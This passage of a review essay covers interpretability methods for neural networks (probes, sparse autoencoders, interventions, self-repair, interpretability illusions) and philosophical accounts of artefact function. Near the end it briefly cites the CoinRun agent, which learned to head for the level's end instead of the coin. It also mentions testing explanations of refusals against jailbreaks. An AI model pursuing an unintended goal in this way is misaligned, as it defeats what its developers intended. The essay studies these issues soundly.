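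These last two figures help to reconcile the studies. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's effect on the network's overall performance, so a unit that the network needed only for ski resorts would hardly have registered. They also studied selectivity for the classes that the network had to name. A snow detector may have a low selectivity score because it responds to a feature shared by several classes. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for such features.

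In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the units by importance and then looked at their labels. The experiment therefore shows that important units often have sensible labels, but not that a labelled unit is likely to be important. Their finding that units important to more classes also matched concepts more closely is better evidence of a general link between labels and importance.

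*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is sceptical of this line of work. It notes that even the best examples in the original 2017 version of the labelling method had an overlap of at most 30%. It finds the results of deleting units unconvincing, because performance on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Bau and colleagues deleted 20 units chosen for their effect and found much larger drops in performance. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how many units researchers delete and how they choose them.

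### Labels that interventions bore out

In their second experiment, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. They labelled its units by comparing activity with the objects in the finished pictures, then intervened on the labelled units. Deleting 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree area. Other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors only where they were plausible, such as in place of a window but not in the sky.

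Here the correlation predicted the effect well, perhaps because the network was a generator. In a classifier, a unit's activity when a tree is present may be a by-product of detecting the tree. In a generator, the unit is active before the picture exists, so the tree can't have activated it. An earlier common cause could still have produced both the activity and the tree, and the deletion was needed to rule that out.

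In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features involved in tasks such as copying a word that had followed an earlier pattern, or applying a made-up rule given in the prompt. They used three types of sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They selected features purely by activity, requiring each to be active on at least 90% of all examples of a task, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the prompt families. The words were different each time, so a feature that merely detected a particular word would fail.

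This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features for each combination of task and autoencoder. Hoang and colleagues deleted each set and tested the model only on examples it had originally got right. As controls, they deleted equally large sets of other features that were active about as often and as strongly.

| Task and autoencoder | Features deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after control deletions |
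|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding a label, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a rule, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Deleting the selected features did more damage than the average control deletion in all 12 combinations. So a strict correlational test picked out features the model needed, although the first row shows the effect could be small. The experiment deleted whole sets, so it doesn't show that every feature in a set matters.

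### Labels and effects in sparse autoencoders

Most work on autoencoders uses a much weaker test than Hoang and colleagues did. It ranks features by how closely their activity follows some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Deleting the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability that a model would say "Turkish", even though it altered the activations four times as much as deleting the feature ranked 23rd. Deleting the 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

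A feature can also match a property well enough to read it but not to intervene on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses a toy model whose true features are known, points out that a learned direction can line up exactly with the right feature while the autoencoder fails to activate that direction when the feature is present. The direction may also have the wrong sign. A probe can read a property equally well from the negated direction, but adding that direction to the activations will push the model the opposite way.

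Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared labels with effects on a larger scale. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For interpretability, they used the familiar test of how well automatic labels predict a feature's activity on new texts. For usefulness, they added features to the model's activations while it wrote, and another language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score combines them:

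steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, the score is 0 too.

Wang and colleagues then compared all 4,005 possible pairs of autoencoders to see whether the one with the better labels also steered better. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if there is no association. They found a τ of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so, leaving ties aside, the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

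The association was strongest, at 0.54, among the autoencoders with the fewest active features, and slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero, among those with the most. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues considered only features that strongly affected the model's confidence about the next word. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But choosing features for their effect probably also leaves less variation in steering for labels to predict, which may explain part of the drop.

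The study is weaker evidence about use than it looks, for two reasons. It compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature has a more predictable effect than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary. The steering score also measures how well a person can control the model with a feature, not how much the model relies on that feature when nobody interferes. A feature that made the text incoherent would score zero for steering despite its large effect.

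Steering results are also sensitive to the experimental setup. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They extracted features and steered with them, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. Anthropic's researchers had checked their labels for features by turning the features up or down and looking for the expected effect on the output. If a small change in the settings can make that effect appear or disappear, one successful demonstration is a weak check on a label.

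Hoang and colleagues show why a feature's effect may vary even when the model relies on it. Each time they deleted a feature, they recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed, then compared these changes across prompts. Of the 239 features they selected for copying and similar tasks, only 3 changed the scores in roughly the same direction each time. This makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to favour different words. Features connected with facts about cities had more regular effects, but still only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had a single consistent direction.

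A label such as "copying" might therefore be right about what the feature does, but one also needs the prompt to predict which word becomes less likely when someone deletes the feature.

### Comparisons with random numbers

Researchers can test whether a probe's accuracy reflects anything learned in training by running the same probe on a random network. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, unless researchers designed the experiment carefully. Even random embeddings give each word its own list of numbers, which a probe can use to recognise the word, so high accuracy alone can't show that a network has learned grammar.

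Autoencoders face a similar challenge. Hoang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of training them. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones at probing with a few features and at making targeted edits to a model. The result suggests that good scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the units in which the model stores the information. It doesn't suggest that the information was missing from the model, since the language model was trained normally. It also means that a successful edit doesn't guarantee that a feature is meaningful, so interventions need comparisons with random baselines as much as probes do.

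### How far readability predicts use

The studies don't yield a single figure for how well readability predicts use. Their correlations run from −0.43 to about 0.3, but they compare different things, from the importance of a unit to the steering score of an entire autoencoder. We can get further by asking how often a property would be readable if the network did *not* use it:

odds of use, given that it is readable = prior odds × P(readable | used) / P(readable | not used)

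Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network uses a property, that a property it uses can always be read from it, and that one it doesn't use can be read 80% of the time. Finding that the property can be read then raises the probability that the network uses it to only about 56%. If an unused property could be read just 10% of the time, the same finding would raise the probability to 91%.

These percentages are invented, but the experiments suggest which case is closer to the truth. Tense and number are common properties of language that pretrained word embeddings already carry, so a probe will often find them whether or not the task needs them. Being able to read such a property from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Control tasks reduce false readings that come from the probe, but not the amount of unused information in the network.

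Readability is better evidence of use when an unused feature would be unlikely to pass the test. Hoang and colleagues' features had to stay active across a thousand families of prompts with changing words, and deleting them usually did serious damage. The feature's position also matters, because a unit in an image generator can affect everything that comes after it, while the last layer of a language model may still hold information that only earlier layers needed. Even in the favourable cases, researchers found good candidates through correlation but had to delete them to learn which sets the network depended on.

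Failing to read information from a network can be more informative than succeeding because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model can't use information that isn't there. Ravichander and colleagues also think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But a linear probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form, so *Refit the Probe* repeats one of its analyses with a nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe recovered nothing more where the linear one had recovered little, which makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed information stored in such a form.

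## Whether interventions establish a mechanism

Researchers have to delete or replace parts of a network to learn which ones it depends on, but the results may still fit more than one account of how the network works. If they do, the distinction mechanists draw between correlation and intervention is partly a matter of degree.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Explaining such a network means identifying the simpler logical steps it performs and the neurons that carry them out. For example, it might compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both results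 are 1.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while staying consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

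There are so many readings because a researcher has to choose the boundary above which a neuron's activation counts as 1. A gate's output is always 0 or 1, but an activation can be any number. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 if neither input is 1, 0.5 if one is, and 1 if both are. The neuron is an OR gate with a boundary at 0.25 and an AND gate with one at 0.75. In one of the trained networks, the same neuron counted as "not both" with a boundary at −0.003 and as "neither" with one at 0.321.

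Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for the algorithm's variables. They test each candidate match with interchange interventions, which copy activations between runs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching their variables to neurons that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

The 45,543 readings are a weaker objection to the mechanist than they appear, because each reading only had to be consistent with how the circuit behaved without intervention. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they all passed the intervention tests.

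Some of the rivals are also very similar. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and listed every match that passed. The 12 matches came from only four formulas. Two of the four describe the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped, and the other two just check "A or B" a second time. The matches differ in which of two neurons stands for "A or B", but all 12 assign "A and B", or its opposite, to the same neuron.

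Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

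These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think somebody would have to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### An alignment that does the computing

Many researchers now match an algorithm's variables to directions in a layer instead of to neurons. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the layer's activations into new quantities, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene, they apply the map, replace one quantity with its value from another run, and reverse the map to convert the result back into activations.

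The map can do some of the work that researchers then credit to the network. Suppose that one layer simply holds three inputs, a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once. A map can redescribe a and b as:

u = a + b

v = a − b

With the base input (1, 2, 3), u is 3 and v is −1. If we replace u with 9, its value for the source input (4, 5, 6), and keep v at −1, then a becomes 4 and b becomes 5. The network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as we would expect if it added a and b first. The prediction also holds for every other pair of base and source inputs. But the network computes neither a + b nor b + c first, and a map based on b + c and b − c would equally support the claim that it adds b and c first.

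Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If the map can be any reversible function, there is always one that aligns a network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
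- The network has room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the map can recover the network's input from its activations. Researchers can then build the map to select, for any intervention, activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Such a map contains the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

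Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps in experiments. In one, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and only the two larger ones had learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with versions of all four models whose weights were still random.

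Restricting the map to linear functions, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, made the results more informative. As the largest model was trained, the score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. But this restriction needs justifying, because there is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. A linear map would miss that information, while a flexible one might supply the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even a linear map can supply a step of the algorithm, as the sum-and-difference map does.

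The choice of map can also change where researchers locate a variable. In a small network trained to judge whether two comparisons gave the same answer, linear maps matched the algorithm's variables much worse in the third layer than in the first two, while flexible maps matched them almost perfectly in all three.

Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. The alignment failed when the test sentences contained different names from those used to train the map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

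As with probes, it helps to test an alignment on an untrained network too. If the alignment works equally well on a network with random weights, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### What deleting a part can hide

Deleting a component doesn't require choosing a map, but the rest of the network may respond in ways that hide the component's contribution. Attention heads are components of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the model finally turns into a score for every possible next word. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the correct word's score.

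If nothing else changed, deleting a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the score by 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the score often falls by less. They define:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If the score is expected to fall by 0.5 but falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested several families of language model on ordinary training text, replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head's normal output.

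Two causes of self-repair don't require a backup system. The first is normalisation. Before computing its scores, a model divides the running total by a measure of that total's size. Suppose, as a simplification, that the total is two numbers, (8, 6), and the first determines the correct word's score. The total's length is 10, so the score is 8/10, or 0.8. If a head supplied 3.5 of the 8, its direct effect was 3.5/10, or 0.35. Without the head, the total is (4.5, 6), its length is 7.5, and the score is 0.6. The score falls by only 0.2 because dividing by a smaller length increases the contribution of everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide.

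The second cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, together they add 0.3. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda say it becomes unclear what a component's "true effect" is in such cases. The head adds 1 by itself, but its presence makes a difference of only 0.3, so a researcher has to say which quantity an experiment measured. Neither figure shows what operation the head performs, so we can know that a component is causally relevant without knowing its causal role.

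Self-repair is usually incomplete. Researchers looking for a circuit mainly need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and the most important components matter so much more than the rest that they should still stand out. But researchers could misclassify a borderline component.

Deleting parts can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend against setting a component's output to zero, a common practice that can greatly change the size of the running total. Researchers can also hold the normalisation fixed while they intervene.

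### Switching on an unused pathway

An intervention can also make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

p = x, q = 0, r = x

y = 2q + r

Only r carries the signal from the input to the output. Nothing uses p, although it always matches the input. Changing q would change the output, but q is always 0.

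Suppose a researcher treats the direction midway between p and q as a feature. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes p + q from 1 to 5 and leaves p − q and r unchanged. The units (p, q, r) therefore change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The signal normally travels only through r. The direction seems to carry x because patching it makes the network behave as if the input were 5. The patch has this effect because the direction combines p, which correlates with the input, and q, which affects the output. Patching either unit alone would have changed nothing.

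Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, and each patch inserted information about the order of the names from another sentence. They measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the model's tendency to favor the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

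| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All the neurons of one layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part nothing reads | 13.5% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part nothing reads | 127.5% |

Replacing one direction in the layer nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, even though replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The researchers then removed the part of the direction that can't affect later components, and most of the effect disappeared. Removing that part should make little difference if the direction carries the signal. The direction in the running total passed the same test. A misleading direction is easy to find in such a layer because at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect downstream.

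The finding may also explain why researchers could change a language model's answer about a fact by editing weights where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating an unused pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They also argue that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

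Makelov and colleagues concede that their three-unit example depends on how one describes the hidden layer. If we rotate the coordinates, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They don't think this applies to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. They also consider whether the layer might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one. This is possible, but they think it unlikely because their results suggest that a great many layers would have to contain such pairs.

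According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue, among other things, that the disputed explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. This is a good defence if the aim is control. But a claim about the mechanism has to identify what carries the signal when nobody intervenes, and the result of replacing the whole layer is evidence that the disputed direction does not carry it.

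### Matrices or cosets

Networks trained on group multiplication show how the same evidence can suggest different algorithms. A mathematical group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards. Each network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to output the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks turn shuffles into matrices (grids of numbers) and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues, who studied shuffles of five and six cards, concluded in 2024 that the networks use cosets. A coset here is a set of shuffles that have something in common, such as all those that move the card in position 1 to position 3.

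With three cards, we can see why the evidence is so similar. Let M(g) be a grid with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle g moves the card in position j to position i, and a 0 otherwise. Then:

M(a)M(b) = M(ab)

A network could multiply the two grids and score each possible answer by how many 1s its grid has in the same places as M(ab). The correct answer scores 3, and every other answer scores 1 or 0.

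But each entry in a grid also shows whether a shuffle belongs to a particular coset. For example, the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 exactly when the shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 3. A neuron that tracks this entry fits both accounts perfectly, and both predict that deleting it could make the network's answers worse. The published accounts use more general matrices and cosets, and they differ about how the network combines a and b, so researchers need an experiment on that step to decide between them.

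A later team, which included Louis Jaburi, used proofs to test the explanations. Five cards have 120 shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs. Running the network on every pair proves how accurate it is but doesn't explain how it works. An explanation that captures the network's structure should allow a proof of minimum accuracy that takes less computation. The team's own explanation, a step towards unifying the earlier two, gave strong guarantees for many but not all of the team's networks.

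A short proof with a strong guarantee is good evidence that an explanation captures much of what matters. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only good one, since another might lead to an equally good proof.

### Checking a model that stands in for another

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work traces circuits in a replacement model, which raises the further question of whether the original model works the same way. The researchers train interpretable features to replace some of the original model's components, then trace how these features affect one another on a given prompt. For each prompt, they correct for whatever the features fail to reproduce and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. These steps make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

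To test this, the researchers strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the traced circuit predicts. They can also make the same change in the replacement model and compare the effects. A replacement that computed the same answer differently could match the original's output and still fail these tests. Passing them is evidence for the connections tested on that prompt. It doesn't explain the attention patterns, because the replacement takes them from the original.

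### What interventions rule out

The XOR network gives a rough idea of how much interventions can contribute. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas that all have the same outputs as the network, so comparing outputs would not have ruled out any of them, but interventions ruled out 52.

Interventions can show whether an output depends on a part of the network, which correlations alone cannot do, as the network with the unused unit h2 illustrates. When the question is which algorithm the network uses, the advantage of interventions is closer to a matter of degree, because they rule out some candidates without necessarily leaving only one.

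Interventions also leave a different kind of uncertainty than correlations do. A correlation can leave us not knowing a causal fact, such as whether anything reads h2. In the XOR networks, researchers know every weight and can calculate the result of any intervention, but they can't settle which simplified description to call *the* mechanism. For a large language model, researchers usually face both problems, since they can carry out only a small share of the possible interventions.

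Demanding a single correct description may be unreasonable. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, yet few people would deny that physicists can explain how a pendulum swings. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. These tests might rule out some competing explanations, but nobody has shown that they would always leave only one.

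It is more reasonable to ask researchers to claim only what the surviving explanations share. Joshi and colleagues make this precise by calling a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation in the class. In the XOR network with 12 matches, the neuron that stands for "A and B" meets this condition, but the neuron that stands for "A or B" does not. Something similar may be true of sparse autoencoders, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible.

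Some claims require researchers to rule out rival explanations. If two explanations of a chatbot's refusals fit every experiment so far but predict different responses to a new kind of jailbreak, a developer who relies on either one needs to test that jailbreak. If both predict the same results for every intervention and input that matters, the developer can use whichever is simpler.

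## Functions given by designers

Someone who knew a network's mechanism completely might still not know what any part of it was for. In the small network where nothing reads h2, the equations are the same whether an engineer added h2 as a spare or it was left over from training. The difference is in what somebody intended, which suggests a simple account of function, on which a thing is for whatever its makers intend it to do.

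### Intentions and use plans

Koslicki's *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (2023) describes the view that an artefact, meaning anything people make for a purpose, is what its original author intended it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander holds that an artefact has its function as soon as a designer selects it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. A bird's wings, by contrast, acquired their function over a long evolutionary history. On this view, a new kind of can opener is for opening cans even if it jams on the first one.

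This account fits a clock well. The clockmaker chose each gear to turn at a particular rate, so each gear has a function, while the ticking may be only a by-product.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, argue that an artefact has a function only within a use plan, a series of actions with objects that somebody carries out to reach a goal. The plan for making coffee includes putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter. Designers work out such plans and pass them on. On this theory, a person can justifiably say that a thing has the function of doing φ, relative to a plan, under three conditions:

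- Intention: the person believes that the thing can do φ, and that the plan reaches its goals partly for this reason.
- Causal role: the person can justify these beliefs.
- Evolution: the person has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held the beliefs.

A car both carries people and makes noise, but its function is to carry people, because the plan for using a car relies only on that. One object can have different functions under different plans. Aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose now and then, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day.

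The developers of a chatbot can meet all three conditions for the model as a whole. They couldn't have met these conditions for its individual features, because they had no beliefs about most of the features. But researchers can write a use plan for a feature later. If developers attach an alarm to h2, h2 acquires the function of indicating that the input is 1. This function comes from the developers' plan, and it doesn't explain anything the network did before they made the plan.

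### Functions that nobody planned

Even for ordinary objects, it can be hard to say whose intention counts. Beth Preston raises this as one objection to the idea that makers' intentions give artefacts their functions, according to a review of her book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For a language model, the people whose intentions might count include the company's managers, the engineers who ran the training, the people who rated its answers and the customers who use it.

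Preston also thinks that people's intentions depend on the things already around them. People intend to make plates in cultures that already have plates, and they intend to put plates under flowerpots only where they have both. On her account, a thing has a proper function if people kept reproducing its predecessors for some effect, and it can have further functions because of how people use it now.

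A part could acquire a function that nobody intended. Suppose a manufacturer paints the base of a pan black to hide scratches. The black base happens to brown food better, so cooks keep buying the pan and the manufacturer keeps making it, though none of them knows why the food tastes good. Browning food could eventually become a function of the black base. A model's features might acquire functions in the same way if a developer kept reusing a training recipe because customers liked the results, without learning which feature they liked.

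Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, also denies that an artifact's inventor has final authority over its function. He treats the inventor as just another user, who may know more about the device but can be wrong about what it is good for. If someone uses an obsolete mainframe computer as a heavy anchor, its designers' plans are only of historical interest.

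These examples show that intentions aren't the only source of functions, but intentions may still matter. The can opener that jams has no history of successful use and can't open cans now. If it has a function, the most obvious source is its inventor's intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about prototypes in general.

### Working out a design without its designer

Archaeologists often have to work out what an object was for when nobody is left to ask. Dennett's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Researchers calculated how fast its wheels would turn and found that it would have been an accurate model of the planets' motions as the Greeks understood them. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly built as one. Similarly, if an object would have been very bad at removing the stones from cherries,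 that is evidence that it was not a cherry stoner.

This reasoning belongs to what Dennett calls the design stance. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) contrasts it with his other two ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we predict a radio's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we assign a function to each part and assume that the parts suit their functions and are working. In the intentional stance, we treat something like a chess computer as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. We choose whichever stance gives accurate predictions with the least effort.

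Vermaas and colleagues find Dennett's design stance ambiguous. Sometimes it assumes only that a thing has parts with functions, and sometimes it also assumes a designer who had reasons for choosing them. They propose separating these into two stances. A researcher who predicts GPT-2's behaviour by treating a neuron as a citation detector needs to assume only that the model has parts with functions. If the predictions succeed, the description is useful, but their success is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the neuron to detect citations.

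Inferring a purpose from a good fit is also riskier in a trained network than in the Greek mechanism. Somebody chose the mechanism's gears, so their agreement with the planets' motions is unlikely to be an accident. In a trained network, a difference between parts may only be left over from the starting weights, like the stronger path in the network with two weights.

### Whether a feature can inherit a function

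Developers of a trained network have purposes in mind for the whole network and for the parts they design, such as attention heads, which they include to bring information from earlier words to the current one. But nobody decided that neuron 131 in GPT-2's fifth layer should respond to citations. Similarly, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 emerged from training, while a researcher built a copy of them by hand. Only the copy's neurons have individual functions given by a designer, because the researcher set their weights for a purpose.

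A feature might still inherit a function from the purpose of the whole. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a thing can get a function from whatever produced it. A thing has a direct proper function if selection favoured its ancestors for producing some effect. For example, a mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the direct proper function of producing a colour that matches the animal's surroundings. If the chameleon sits on a shade of brown that no chameleon has sat on before, its new colour has no history of selection, but it has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon.

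Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, gives a definition. A product has F2 as a derived function if and only if:

1. its producer has the functions F1 and F2;
2. the producer performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. the producer made the product in roughly the way that normally explains how it performs F1.

For the chameleon, F1 is producing a matching colour and F2 is hiding the animal.

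Millikan thinks human intentions also have an evolved function, which is to produce things that achieve the intended purpose. A language model could then inherit its purpose, predicting the next word, from its developers' intentions. We can extend this to features by taking the training procedure as the producer, the production of useful features as F1 and accurate prediction as F2. Developers run the training for this purpose, so we can grant the first two conditions. Neuron 131 then inherits the function of helping GPT-2 predict the next word.

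But almost every useful feature in GPT-2 would then inherit the same function. We could get a more specific one by extending the comparison with the chameleon. Its skin mechanism has the general function of matching the background, and the background determines which colour that requires. Perhaps training likewise has the general function of producing features that suit the text, and the citations in the text determine which features those are.

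But we know what it means for two colours to match, and can check by comparing the skin with the bark. "Suits the text" means only that the feature lowers the training loss. Neuron 131 might do so by detecting citations, or by detecting numbers near brackets. We would have to study the neuron to find out which, and the developers' intentions wouldn't help.

The definition also leaves the status of h2 unclear. Its third condition requires the product to have arisen in roughly the normal way, but Roloff says the definition doesn't specify how close to normal the process must be. An unused unit might therefore have inherited a function that it fails to perform, or it might never have had a function.

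### Whose purpose the system serves

The function a feature inherits also depends on the purpose of the whole system, which can be controversial. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives loan applicants a credit score. They suggest that the meaning of one of its states may depend on the state's function, and therefore on the system's purpose. They list three possible sources of that purpose: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the AI system, and the goals of the humans and the AI system taken together.

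The choice matters for individual features. SmartCredit was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given past applicants. Suppose those assessors distrusted people who liked French films. A feature that detects such people would bring SmartCredit's scores closer to the assessors' scores, but might not help predict who repays a loan.

If the purpose comes from the designers, who wanted accurate assessments, the feature doesn't serve it. If the purpose is survival, and the bank keeps whichever version agrees best with its old assessors, the feature helps the system survive. If we consider the bank and SmartCredit together, the answer depends on what the bank wants from the scores.

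Cappelen and Dever propose adopting whichever of the three notions of purpose would give us, as interpreters, the most knowledge, but they admit that it is far from obvious which one would. The network's weights and activations would be the same under all three, so we can't determine which notion to adopt by studying them.

### Intentions in writing

For many systems, the purpose of the whole is on record. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. It states the purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so regulators don't have to guess what the engineers intended. The purpose affects which rules apply. For example, a system for scoring people's creditworthiness,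 such as SmartCredit, generally counts as high-risk.

This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models because their developers may not know what customers will use them for. The Act has separate rules for these models. Under the Act, a business can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A bank might do this by using a general chatbot to score loan applicants. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the bank would have written a new use plan for the chatbot, although nothing inside the model had changed.

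Some developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the behaviour the company intends, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in 2026, describes the character and values it hopes the model will have. Both companies acknowledge that their models may not fully match these descriptions. Training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend. For example, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in the game CoinRun learned to head for the end of the level instead.

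A published specification can settle whether the developer intended a behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon. But if deleting a direction in the activations stops the refusals, we can't learn from the specification whether that direction represents the judgement that a request is harmful or only triggers the wording of the refusal.

*Knowledge of artefact functions* argues that we know what artefacts are for mainly through testimony, under a division of labour in which designers tell users how they ought to use things. Developers can't give this testimony about a model's learned features, because they never had any intentions for those features.

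### What counts as a malfunction

A broken clock still has the function of telling the time, which is why we can call it broken. A malfunction is a failure to do what a thing is supposed to do, so we can identify one only if we have a standard.

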